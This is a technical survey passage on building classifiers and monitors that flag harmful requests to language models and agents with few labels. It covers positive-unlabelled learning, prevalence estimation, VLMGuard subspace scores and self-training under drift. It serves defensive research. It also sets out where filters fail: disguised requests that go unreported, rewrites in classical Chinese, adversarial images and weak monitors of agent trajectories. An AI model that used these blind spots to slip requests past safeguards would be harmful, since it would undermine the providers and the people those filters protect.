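Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found that the formula fails when the classifier is flexible enough to memorise the confirmed cases. Suppose a neural network scores each of 100 confirmed cases at 0.999 and everything in the traffic at 0.01. With the logarithmic loss, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010, and π E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] is 0.005 × −ln 0.001 ≈ 0.035. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimated loss on benign requests of about −0.025, but an average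 of non-negative losses cannot be negative. Training can push the total down without limit by moving the confirmed scores closer to 1, even if the network learns nothing about other harmful requests. A network that had learned to recognise other harmful requests would also give high scores to those hidden in the traffic, which would raise E_U[ℓ(f, −1)].

The remedy is to stop the benign part from going below zero:

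R̃(f) = π E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + max(0, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π E_P[ℓ(f, −1)])

When the difference is negative for a small batch of training examples, training takes a step that raises it. Taking the maximum makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

Kiryo and colleagues tested the change by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. With the original formula, the training risk fell below zero while the test risk rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest test risk, below that of a supervised network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

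An earlier theorem, which they restate, indicates how many benign labels the unlabelled data can replace. With n_P confirmed cases, n_U unlabelled requests and n_N verified benign ones, positive-unlabelled learning has a tighter error bound than supervised learning if

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

For 100 confirmed cases, a million unlabelled requests and a prevalence of 0.5%, the left side is 0.0015, so supervised learning would need about 440,000 verified benign requests to match it. But the bound is too loose in this example to rule out missing every harmful request, because one of its terms alone is 0.0054 at 95% confidence, while a classifier that flags nothing has a risk of only 0.005.

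### Treating all traffic as benign

A simpler method is to label all the traffic benign and train an ordinary classifier to tell it from the confirmed cases. Elkan and Noto showed in 2008 why this can work. They assumed that every harmful request has the same probability c of being confirmed and that no benign request ever is. Then

P(confirmed | x) = c · P(harmful | x)

The classifier estimates the left side. Since c is the same for every request, the scores rank requests in the same order as the true probabilities of harm. But the threshold has to be lowered. If c is 0.1, even a request that is certainly harmful scores only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

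Treating unlabelled traffic as benign also works for comparing classifiers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that an AUROC computed this way ranks classifiers in the same order as the true AUROC. An unlabelled harmful request outscores a confirmed one half the time, so a true AUROC of A becomes (1 − π)A + π/2, where π is the harmful share of unlabelled traffic. If that share is 1%, 0.95 becomes 0.9455.

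At that prevalence, 99% of the "benign" labels are correct, but the errors are spread unevenly. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 unlabelled requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and 600 of the harmful ones fall in the same region as 200 benign requests. The provider also has 100 confirmed harmful requests, distributed like those in the batch.

| Part of the traffic | Unlabelled requests | Harmful among them | Wrong "benign" labels | Confirmed cases | Average score learned |
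|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region where harm concentrates | 800 | 600 | 75% | 60 | 7.0% |
| Everything else | 99,200 | 400 | 0.4% | 40 | 0.04% |

The region still scores far above the rest, as Elkan and Noto's result predicts. But within it, the classifier has to find the 200 benign requests using 60 confirmed cases and 800 "benign" labels, three quarters of which are wrong. A flexible classifier may instead fit accidental differences between the harmful requests that staff confirmed and those they did not.

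In practice the damage can be large. In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) randomly hid some of the positive labels in 14 numerical tabular datasets, in which 1% to 14% of examples were positive. They measured AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of positives. The table gives averages with 25% and 75% of the positives labelled. All the tree-based methods except the random forest use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

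| Method | AUROC, 25% | AUROC, 75% | AUPRC, 25% | AUPRC, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative risk, neural network | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Unlabelled treated as negative, trees | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Non-negative risk, trees | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Non-negative risk with focal loss, trees | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Random forest adapted to unlabelled data | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
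| All labels, trees | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Treating unlabelled examples as negative lost most of the ranking quality that full labels gave, even though the positives were labelled at random. The theorem applies to a classifier that estimates the probabilities exactly, and some of these tables had fewer than 30 positives. Kiryo and colleagues' method recovered much of the loss with trees but was close to chance with a neural network. Zavitsanos and Paliouras did not tune the settings, so a tuned network might do better. Still, the risk formula does not guarantee a useful classifier when positives are rare.

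Their own method uses the focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label. This reduces the loss to a thousandth of its ordinary value at p = 0.9, but only to an eighth at p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on difficult examples instead of the many easy negatives. With trees, this raised AUPRC by 8 or 9 points over the ordinary non-negative risk.

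### Estimating the prevalence

The positive-unlabelled risk requires a value for π. A random labelled sample gives only a rough estimate when harm is rare, but confirmed cases provide another route. For any region A of the space of requests, let U(A) be the share of traffic in the region and P(A) the share of harmful requests in it. Harmful requests alone account for π P(A) of the traffic, so U(A) must be at least that large, and

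π ≤ U(A)/P(A)

Suppose the requests that an existing classifier scores highest make up 0.3% of traffic and 40% of confirmed cases. Then π is at most 0.003/0.4 = 0.75%. An estimator can search for the region where this ratio is lowest. The ratio equals π if the region contains no benign requests.

Without such a region, π is not identifiable, however much traffic the provider collects. If there is at least one benign request for every two harmful ones everywhere, because trainers ask for fake bank emails too, the ratio never falls below 1.5π. With a true prevalence of 0.5%, the estimate is then at least 0.75%. Smaller values fit the data equally well, because some of the requests that look just like confirmed cases could be benign, and only labels could show whether they are.

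A wrong value rescales the scores. If the provider uses π′ instead of π, a classifier trained on unlimited data with the logarithmic loss gives each request a score of

(π′/π) · P(harmful | x)

as long as this stays below 1. If the true prevalence is 0.5% and the provider assumes 1%, a threshold of 0.5 flags every request that is more than 25% likely to be harmful. If it assumes 0.1%, no score can exceed 0.2, and the same threshold flags nothing. The order of the requests is unaffected, so a provider that doubts its estimate can still use the ranking.

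Kiryo and colleagues tried values for the share of positives between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true share. Values that were too low generally did more harm than values that were too high, and on three of four datasets a value 10% or 20% too high gave the best result. They suggest that a higher value makes the maximum take effect more often and so limits overfitting. The true share in those datasets was between 40% and 50%, and a share that large is much easier to estimate to within 20% than a small one.

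Removing confirmed cases from the logs also changes the prevalence of what remains. If the provider has caught and removed a share c of harmful requests, the prevalence in the rest is

(1 − c)π/(1 − cπ)

With π at 0.5% and c at 40%, this is 0.30%. A formula that still uses 0.5% subtracts too much from the loss on unlabelled traffic. Wang and colleagues found that many published experiments had this mismatch, and that the affected algorithms got worse as the number of labelled positives increased. Putting the labelled positives back into the unlabelled set when calculating its loss fixes the problem. In one photograph task, this raised the non-negative method's accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5%. A provider that stores blocked requests separately should therefore return them to the traffic before training, and must update π as the traffic changes.

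### Choosing an algorithm

Developers of positive-unlabelled methods need to choose settings and decide when to stop training. According to Wang and colleagues, many published methods relied for these choices on a validation set that included labelled negatives, which such methods are supposed to do without. They re-evaluated 17 algorithms on four datasets, two of them made up of photographs, and compared choosing settings and stopping points with and without true labels. On one photograph task, an algorithm called Holistic-PU had an accuracy of 81.8% when they selected its settings with true labels and 50.2% when they used a measure based only on positive and unlabelled examples. About half of the test photographs were positive, so 50.2% is no better than guessing.

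That measure, proxy accuracy, is 2π times the recall on labelled positives plus the share of unlabelled examples that the classifier does not flag. Its expected value is the true accuracy plus π. When harms are rare, a classifier that flags nothing scores well on proxy accuracy, just as it does on true accuracy. The AUROC computed from unlabelled data avoids this problem but does not show where to set the threshold. One algorithm that Wang and colleagues selected by this AUROC had a true AUROC of 92.6% and an accuracy of 50.0%. Operators are better off estimating recall and the false positive rate separately at the threshold they intend to use.

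No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early ones performed well. With the correction for removed positives, the original formula without the maximum reached 85.9% accuracy on that photograph task, compared with 87.1% for the best algorithm. Published scores alone give a provider little reason to adopt a complicated recent method.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, avoid tuning for each task by training a small neural network on synthetic datasets with known labels. Given a new task's labelled positives and unlabelled examples, the network returns a probability for each unlabelled example without further training. Its AUROC averaged 0.882 on 20 tasks built from real tables, compared with 0.841 for the best of four other methods. But the network was trained on examples with at most 20 features and on class shares between 10%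 and 90%, so request vectors with hundreds of coordinates and a prevalence of 1% are both outside its training range. The method also assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample.

### Confirmed cases are not a random sample

A provider's confirmed cases are usually requests that an earlier filter flagged or somebody reported. The filter catches requests like those it was built to detect. A person who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to report the exchange, so reports come mainly from users offended by a reply or from outsiders who traced an attack back to the service. Both sources are therefore likely to miss disguised requests that succeed.

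Suppose half of harmful requests are blunt and half are disguised, and a new classifier catches all the blunt ones, misses all the disguised ones and raises no false alarms.

| Kind of harmful request | Share of harmful requests | Chance of confirmation | Share of confirmed cases | Caught by the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 90% | 90% | All |
| Disguised | 50% | 10% | 10% | None |

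Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms and has a true recall of 50%, but a recall of 90% on the confirmed cases. At 0.5% prevalence, its true risk is 0.25% of traffic, all of it missed requests. The positive-unlabelled formula estimates the missed requests at 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.05% of traffic and the false alarms at 0.25% − 0.45% = −0.20%, which the maximum replaces with zero. The estimated risk is therefore a fifth of the true risk. If the false-alarm estimate is clearly negative before taking the maximum on requests held out from training, this is a warning that the confirmed cases are unrepresentative or that the assumed prevalence π is too high.

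Zavitsanos and Paliouras derive the bias in general. Let e(x) be the probability that a harmful request x is confirmed, and c its average over harmful requests. Without the maximum, the expected estimate differs from the true risk by

π Cov_P(e(x)/c, ℓ(f, +1) − ℓ(f, −1))

where Cov_P is the covariance over harmful requests. It is zero if e(x) is constant. In the example it is −0.8π, or −0.4% of traffic. The bias comes from how the provider obtained its cases, so changing the loss function does not remove it.

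Biased selection also invalidates Elkan and Noto's ranking. A classifier trained on confirmed cases estimates e(x) · P(harmful | x), where e(x) is the probability that request x is confirmed if it is harmful. A blunt request that is 60% likely to be harmful scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while a disguised one that is 95% likely to be harmful scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The data determine only the product, so a low score could mean that a request is probably benign or that the old filter rarely catches requests like it. Separating the two factors requires either labels from requests that the old filter did not select or a further assumption, for example about which features influence confirmation.

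### False alarms from agent monitors

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the selection is as biased as it can be. They worked with AI agents' trajectories rather than requests. A trajectory is a record of the actions an agent takes and the results it gets from its tools. A monitor raises an alarm when it classifies a trajectory as unsafe. In four combinations of test data and monitor, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe behaviour. The researchers wanted to rank the alarms so that human reviewers would see the false ones first.

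Here "positive" means safe. Each combination had 40 trajectories that were verified as safe and had raised no alarm, along with a pool of unlabelled alarms. The hidden positives were the safe trajectories among those alarms. In the notation above, e(x) is zero for all of them, so a correction that gives more weight to rarely confirmed cases has no confirmed examples like them to reweight. A standard correction for selection bias reached an AUPRC of 0.541, barely above the 0.534 of the monitor's own scores. A random order would score about 0.49.

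The method first finds the boundary between known safe trajectories and alarms, then moves the safe trajectories' vectors towards it so that they resemble trajectories that only just raised an alarm. It also reduces the training penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that might be false. Three models trained from different random starting points then rank the alarms, and a single model learns from the median of their rankings. Finally, the method adjusts the order using groups of similar trajectories.

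The new method's AUPRC averaged 0.644 over the four combinations, between 5.3 and 17.0 points above eight other positive-unlabelled methods. The method of Kiryo and colleagues scored 0.534, no better than the monitor. If reviewers read the top 5% of each ranking, or 27 alarms in all, they would find about 23 false alarms with the new method, 17 with the best of the eight others, 12 with the monitor's scores and 13 with a random selection. The new method's AUPRC rose from 0.593 with 10 verified safe trajectories per combination to 0.665 with 80.

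The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Yan and colleagues calculated a stand-in for the share of safe trajectories among the alarms by comparing the alarms with the known safe cases. The result was between 1.0% and 2.4%, tens of times too low, because false alarms look so unlike trajectories that pass the monitor. They do not present it as an estimate of prevalence, but they used the same figure for the other methods that require a prevalence. Increasing the figure up to eightfold did not bring any of those methods above 0.592, but the increased figure was still too low, at 19% or less.

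The method again did better than the others in a larger test on another benchmark, which had 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false. Its AUPRC was 0.287, compared with 0.244 for the strongest single model among them. The top 5% of its ranking, about 200 alarms, contained 94 false ones. Because more than half of the alarms it ranked as most likely to be false were genuine, Yan and colleagues intend the ranking to set the order of human review, not to dismiss alarms automatically.

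## Finding harmful requests from the shape of the traffic

If harmful requests lie further from the centre of a provider's traffic than benign ones, the provider can rank requests without labels, using a score based on distance. *VLMGUARD* (Du, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) builds a detector on this idea for vision-language models, which take an image and text together. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version with new tests and a fuller theory.

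### From unlabelled prompts to a classifier

Like positive-unlabelled learning, VLMGuard treats unlabelled prompts as a mixture of harmful and benign ones in the proportions π and 1 − π, but it has no confirmed cases to go with them. It works in six steps:

1. Run each unlabelled prompt through the vision-language model and record the vector f that one of its layers produces for the last token.
2. Subtract the average vector μ from every f, so that the centre of the traffic is at zero.
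3. Apply singular value decomposition to the centred vectors. This gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how much the prompts vary along them, with a singular value λⱼ that measures the variation along each.
4. Give each prompt the score κ = (1/k) Σ λⱼ ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩², where the sum runs over the first k directions and ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩ is the prompt's coordinate along vⱼ.
5. Label prompts that score above a threshold T harmful and the rest benign.
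6. Train a small neural network on the vectors to reproduce this split.

Suppose k is 2 and the singular values are 30 and 10. A prompt with coordinates (1, 1) scores ½(30 + 10) = 20. Changing the first coordinate to 3 raises the score to 140, while changing the second to 3 instead raises it only to 60. The formula squares the coordinates, so −3 gives the same score as 3, and it has no term for whether a prompt is harmful.

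The labels in step 5 are pseudo-labels, but they come from the geometry of the traffic instead of a classifier's own predictions. The network in step 6 can score new prompts. In Du and colleagues' tests, it detected harmful prompts better than the raw score did on all four datasets they compared.

Running the network takes 0.25 milliseconds per prompt when the provider's model already computes the vectors. If the main model does not expose its vectors, the provider can run a small open model in front of it to supply them.

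The method comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) starts with labelled examples of familiar classes and a pool of unlabelled "wild" data. It represents each wild example by a gradient, which describes how training on that example would change a classifier's parameters, and scores the example by the gradient's projection onto the top singular vector. It then trains a second classifier, using the highest-scoring examples as candidate outliers. *HaloScope* (2024) applies a similar procedure to the vectors that represent a language model's answers, to separate true answers from invented ones. It leaves for future work the case where the unlabelled data differ from the test data.

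### How far out a rare group must lie

Let Δ be the distance between the average harmful vector and the average benign one. The variance of the whole mixture is the variance within the two classes plus an extra amount along the line that joins their averages. That extra amount is

π(1 − π)Δ²

This line becomes the top direction only if the extra variance outweighs the other differences between prompts. Suppose prompts of the same class have a variance of 1 along the line and 2 along some other direction, such as topic, and that both are principal directions of the within-class variance. The line then comes first only if the extra variance, π(1 − π)Δ², is greater than the difference of 1 between them.

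| Prevalence | Smallest gap Δ that puts the line first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 10.1 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 |

The standard deviation along the line is 1 within each class, so at 0.5% prevalence the harmful average must be about 14 standard deviations from the benign one. Two bell-shaped groups that far apart would hardly overlap. *Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates the effect of group size. Principal component analysis, which finds the same directions as steps 2 and 3, separated 313 prompts containing a hidden trigger from the rest but failed when there were only 10.

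Using several directions makes the requirement less strict, because the line between the averages can be spread over the first k directions without being any one of them. Let α be the share of the line's squared length that these directions capture, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either class in any direction. Fang and colleagues prove that, without the weights λⱼ and the division by k, the average harmful score exceeds the average benign score by at least

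(1 − 2π) α Δ² − 2kσ²

The factor 1 − 2π comes from centring. The harmful average lies (1 − π)Δ from the overall centre, and the benign average lies πΔ from it. At 0.5% prevalence those distances are 0.995Δ and 0.005Δ. At 50% both are 0.5Δ, so the gap between the averages does not help the score separate harmful requests from benign ones.

For a single direction, the proof guarantees an α of at least ½ if π(1 − π)Δ² is at least twice the largest within-class variance. At 0.5% prevalence, the guarantee requires a gap of at least 20 standard deviations, measured along the direction in which prompts of the same class vary most. α can reach ½ without meeting this condition, and Fang and colleagues rely on measurements instead. On vectors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, the first three directions captured 56% to 65% of the line at 0.5% prevalence, and the first ten captured 80%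 to 89%.

Those are high figures for such a rare group, since ten random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions would capture about 1%. But a high α is not enough to make the bound positive. With ten directions and an α of 0.8, Δ must still exceed about 5σ. The bound also applies only to averages, so a few hundred unusual benign prompts can outrank a handful of harmful ones even if the harmful average is higher.

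The measurements can also be interpreted less favourably. Harmful prompts that make up 0.5% of the traffic add little variance, so the leading directions mostly reflect how benign prompts differ from one another. If these directions still capture most of the line, harmful prompts probably differ from the average prompt in ways that many benign prompts do too.

### Results on three pairs of datasets

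Fang and colleagues built each unlabelled set from public safety datasets, keeping only enough harmful prompts to make up about 0.5% of the set. The table gives AUROC on LLaVA-1.6-7B, another open vision-language model. The last column shows a supervised detector trained on the complete training sets, which contain between 1,326 and 22,377 labelled harmful prompts.

| Datasets | Harmful prompts in the unlabelled set | Harmful share of the test set | VLMGuard | Supervised detector |
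|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption | 80 of 16,103 | 59% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 4 of 981 | 51% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 6 of 1,281 | 45% | 90.5% | 88.1% |

VLMGuard's AUROC averaged 93.0% on LLaVA and 94.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, averaged 89.4% when asked for the probability that a prompt would lead to a harmful answer.

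The classifier also worked on harmful prompts of a kind absent from its unlabelled set. Du and colleagues trained one on prompts whose images contained adversarial noise, small changes to the pixels that made the model answer in a different language. On jailbreak prompts it reached an AUROC of 91.7%, compared with 94.3% for one trained on unlabelled jailbreak data. However, the jailbreak prompts also had adversarial images, while the benign prompts had ordinary ones, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the noise would transfer just as well.

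Fang and colleagues also report recall at fixed false positive rates on VLGuard and MLLMGuard for the classifier on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose AUROC was 94.4%. The table applies those rates to a million requests, 5,000 of which are harmful.

| False positive rate | Recall | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.84% | 95% | 4,750 | 107,858 | 4% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 3,725 | 9,950 | 27% |
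| 0.1% | 33.3% | 1,664 | 995 | 63% |

The last row is uncertain because the test set has only 558 benign prompts. With so few, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false alarms, so the recall depends on the score of the highest-scoring benign prompt.

### What the classifier has learned

An AUROC above 90% is surprising for a method whose training data contained only four or six harmful prompts. AUROC was still 88.2% with a single harmful prompt in the unlabelled set, and Du and colleagues had found a similar 89.0% with one harmful prompt in 800. A network can hardly learn what harm looks like from one example, so most of the signal must come from something other than the harmful prompts.

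In the mixture of VLGuard and MSSBench with 6 harmful prompts, step 5 pseudo-labelled 20 prompts as harmful, but only 5 of them were. The other 15 were unusual benign prompts. Fang and colleagues point out that the split caught 83% of the harmful prompts and was 98.75% accurate. However, labelling every prompt benign would have been 99.5% accurate. The network then learned to separate these 20 prompts from the rest, and it reached an AUROC of 92.0% on the test set.

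Results with other thresholds support the same conclusion. AUROC stayed above 90% even when the researchers set T so that the top 40% of scores counted as harmful. In a mixture of 1,281 prompts, that gives about 512 prompts a harmful pseudo-label, and at most 6 of those labels could be right. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not need a finely tuned threshold and that the network smooths out errors in the pseudo-labels. But if 99% of the harmful labels are wrong, there is almost no correct signal to recover. A simpler explanation is that the network learns which prompts are unusual, and that harmful prompts in these test sets are unusual compared with the benign ones.

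The harmful prompts may be unusual because of which dataset they come from. In the first pairing, every harmful prompt comes from JailBreakV and every benign one from GPT4V-Caption, so a classifier could score perfectly just by recognising the dataset. Fang and colleagues address this concern for the other two pairings by testing on VLGuard alone, which contains both harmful and benign prompts. Their detector's AUROC was 91.1%, compared with 84.1% and 68.8% for two other detectors that use a model's internal vectors. They conclude that the gains do not come from differences between benchmarks.

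This test answers the objection for those two pairings, but prompts within one benchmark can also differ in ways unrelated to harm. Fang and colleagues show examples in which requests for medical or financial advice score much higher than requests to describe the same image. They present this as a sign that the score tracks harm, but a classifier that had learned to tell advice from description would produce the same pattern. That would be a problem for a hospital's or a bank's assistant, whose users routinely ask for advice.

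Another problem is that the method works at high prevalence, where the factor 1 − 2π suggests it should fail. Fang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.8% when 90% of the unlabelled prompts were harmful and 94.9% when 50% were. The factor is zero at 50% prevalence and −0.8 at 90%. When it is negative, the benign prompts should be the ones far from the centre, so steps 5 and 6 would train the network to flag benign prompts.

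Fang and colleagues conclude that the method works without a precise estimate of π. This is a practical advantage over the transductive and positive-unlabelled methods, but it also means that the paper's theory does not explain the results. Harmful prompts may just be more varied than benign ones, which would raise their scores at any prevalence. Fang and colleagues describe their bound as matching an earlier version that had 1 − π in place of 1 − 2π. The two factors are close when harm is rare, but at 50% prevalence 1 − π is 0.5 and 1 − 2π is 0.

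Labels are another possible explanation. Du and colleagues describe VLMGuard as needing no labelled data, but they used 100 labelled validation prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. These choices can rule out settings in which harmful prompts lie near the centre. The layer seems to matter most. When they summed the scores from all layers instead of using the best layer, AUROC on LLaVA fell from 92.9% to 68.0%.

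If a tenth of the 100 validation prompts were harmful, the validation set would contain more harmful prompts than two of the three unlabelled sets. At 0.5% prevalence, a provider would have to read about 10,000 requests to find the 50 harmful ones needed for a balanced set of 100. Anyone with such a set can train a linear probe on it directly, and should check that VLMGuard outperforms that probe before adopting VLMGuard.

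Even with those labels, real traffic would be harder than these mixtures. The benign prompts in each mixture came from one or two public datasets, whereas a live service receives prompts in many languages and for many tasks, so the leading directions would probably reflect language and task. More traffic may not help. When Fang and colleagues held the number of harmful prompts fixed and increased the benign ones from 100 to 1,275, AUROC fell from 97.8% to 92.0%. They suggest periodically removing benign prompts from the unlabelled set. A provider could do this with a lightweight existing filter, but might also remove harmful prompts that the filter misses.

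### The same idea on text alone

Most requests to language models contain no image. When Fang and colleagues ran their method on VLGuard and MSSBench with a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell from 92.0% to 79.7%. That was still well above the 62.8% the same model achieved when asked to judge the prompts. Part of the drop is unavoidable because some of these prompts are harmful only in combination with their image.

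Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used a closely related score on text to remove harmful question-and-answer pairs from fine-tuning data. They omitted the weights and did not train a classifier afterwards. They mixed 3,000 pairs from BeaverTails so that 10% to 30% were harmful, and used 100 labelled pairs to choose k and the threshold.

When 30% of the pairs were harmful and the vectors came from Llama-2, the best AUROC was 68.7%, using one direction. With 16 directions it fell to 57.9%. At the chosen threshold, the one-direction score flagged 59% of the harmful pairs, and 54% of the pairs it flagged were harmful, which implies a false positive rate of about 22%. If only 0.5% of pairs were harmful, then with the same error rates about one flagged pair in 74 would be harmful.

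Filtering still made the fine-tuned model safer. When 25% of the fine-tuning pairs were harmful, filtering reduced the share of answers that a moderation model judged harmful from 39.9% to 28.8%, while removing the same number of pairs at random reduced it only to 37.9%. But this improvement is a poor measure of how well the filter detects harmful pairs. When 30% of the pairs were harmful, 29.6% of answers were judged harmful after imperfect filtering, compared with 32.0% after removing exactly the pairs labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues suggest that some pairs labelled benign also make the model less safe.

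Whether harmful prompts lie outside or inside the safe ones depends on the model. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed the leading principal direction of 200 safe prompts and measured each new prompt's angle to it. Harmful prompts formed a ring outside the safe ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but inside them in the older Qwen2.5-0.5B. A rule that flags the outermost prompts would therefore flag safe prompts in Qwen2.5-0.5B and miss harmful ones.

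Llorente-Saguer's score therefore counts a deviation in either direction as suspicious, and its AUROC was at least 93.7% on all six model variants tested. The harmful prompts' angles were also about a tenth as spread out as the safe prompts' angles, whereas VLMGuard would benefit at high prevalence if the harmful prompts were more spread out than the safe ones. An independent version of HaloScope in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented answers, instead uses training labels to decide whether high or low scores indicate an error, and to choose the number of directions and the pseudo-label threshold.

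If the unlabelled set contains no harmful prompts, the task becomes anomaly detection, where a model of safe prompts flags whatever does not fit. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) studied this on six language models. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-encodes each vector as a list of 16,384 features, of which typically only about 100 are active. Similar prompts tend to activate the same features.

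The simpler method groups the safe prompts into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre on those features. Using many centres suits varied traffic better than using one, because a prompt in an uncommon language can be close to its own cluster but far from the overall average. A second method adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and scores a new prompt by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it.

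The better of the two anomaly detectors reached AUROCs between 79.4% and 93.7%, depending on the language model. A linear probe trained on labelled safe and unsafe prompts reached between 97.2% and 99.3%, beating the detector on every model by 3.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The anomaly detectors also need a set of prompts known to be safe, and raw traffic only approximates such a set.

Chen and colleagues noticed that unsafe prompts fell mostly into a few of the safe clusters. They adjusted the scores separately for each cluster, using a labelled set of less than 1% of the data, and reported nearly optimal detection.

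## Traffic that changes over time

The methods described so far treat unlabelled traffic as a sample of what the classifier will face later. In a live service, users find new tasks and new ways around the filter, harmful requests become more or less common, and the provider revises its policy. Any such difference between the training requests and current ones is a distribution shift. Self-training can sometimes adapt the classifier to slow changes in the requests, but not to a change of policy.

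### Changes in requests, prevalence and policy

Requests can change over time even if a reviewer would still give any particular request the same label. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who rewrite familiar harmful requests in classical Chinese. If such requests lie far from every labelled one, the smoothness assumption can't be used to infer their labels. The classifier still scores them, sometimes with high confidence, and self-training turns the scores into pseudo-labels.

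Changes in benign traffic can also raise the false positive rate. Suppose a filter's threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, and then a security firm signs up and sends 2% of the benign traffic. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of the firm's requests, the overall rate triples to about 0.3%, even though the threshold is unchanged.

Prevalence can change even if harmful and benign requests each look the same as before. If a fraud ring raises prevalence from π = 0.5% to π′ = 2%, recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold stay the same, but the scores are now too low as probabilities. The odds of harm, p/(1 − p), rise for every request by a factor of

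[π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

which is about 4.1 here. A request that scored 0.2 is now about as likely to be harmful as benign. A transductive support vector machine that still labels 0.5% of each batch harmful can catch at most a quarter of the harmful requests. If prevalence falls to 0.1% instead, at least four fifths of its flags are wrong. Pseudo-labels also get worse when prevalence falls. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of harmful pseudo-labels that are correct drops from 82% to 47%.

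A policy change alters the correct labels but not the requests, so unlabelled traffic contains no sign of it. If a provider bans personalised betting tips, its old labels for such requests become wrong, and self-training keeps copying them. If these requests make up 0.3% of traffic, the provider must also raise any constraint on the harmful class's share from 0.5% to 0.8%. However, the provider knows when the policy changed and which requests to relabel.

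### Following a gradual shift

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed what happens when a classifier repeatedly retrains on its own labels as the data move. The first classifier, h₀, learns from labelled requests. For each later period t, the update in the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) is

hₜ = argmin_f Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ₋₁(x))

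where the sum runs over the unlabelled requests of period t, ℓ is the loss, and hₜ₋₁(x) is the pseudo-label from the previous classifier.

A one-dimensional example shows why small steps work. Benign requests lie between −2 and −1, harmful ones lie between 1 and 2, and the boundary is at 0. Each month all requests move 0.8 to the right. After one month the benign requests lie between −1.2 and −0.2, so the old boundary still labels everything correctly, and retraining moves the boundary to the middle of the gap, at 0.8. The same happens the next month. If the provider instead waits three months before retraining, the benign requests lie between 0.4 and 1.4, and the old boundary labels them all harmful. Every request then has the same pseudo-label, so retraining cannot recover the two classes.

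Retraining moves the boundary only if the training procedure favours a wide margin. The old boundary already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so without that preference it could stay where it was. When Kumar and colleagues removed regularisation, the part of training that encourages wide margins, accuracy on gradually rotated handwritten digits fell from 84% to 46%.

Their theorem limits how much one update can hurt. It uses a loss that is 0 for a request well on the correct side of the boundary and at most 1 for any other. Let 1/R be the margin that training tries to keep, and let ρ be the farthest that any request has to move to turn one period's harmful or benign distribution into the next period's. If ρ is smaller than 1/R and prevalence stays constant,

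new loss ≤ (2/(1 − ρR)) × old loss + lowest achievable loss + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

for n unlabelled requests. The factor is 4 if requests move by half the margin, and it never drops below 2. Over many updates the factors multiply, so the guarantee weakens exponentially. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss really does double every two updates, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

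The guarantee is especially weak for rare harms. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has a loss of about 0.5%. For a classifier that starts with a loss of 0.1%, the bound exceeds 0.5% by the third update, even if the traffic hardly changes and unlabelled data are unlimited.

The method did better in practice than its bound guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to classify the gender of American high school pupils in photographs from 1905 to 1935, then tested it on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Accuracy was 75% without adaptation and 77% with self-training on the latest photographs alone. Self-training on photographs from the intervening years in chronological order raised it to 84%, compared with 79% when the same photographs were pooled without regard to date.

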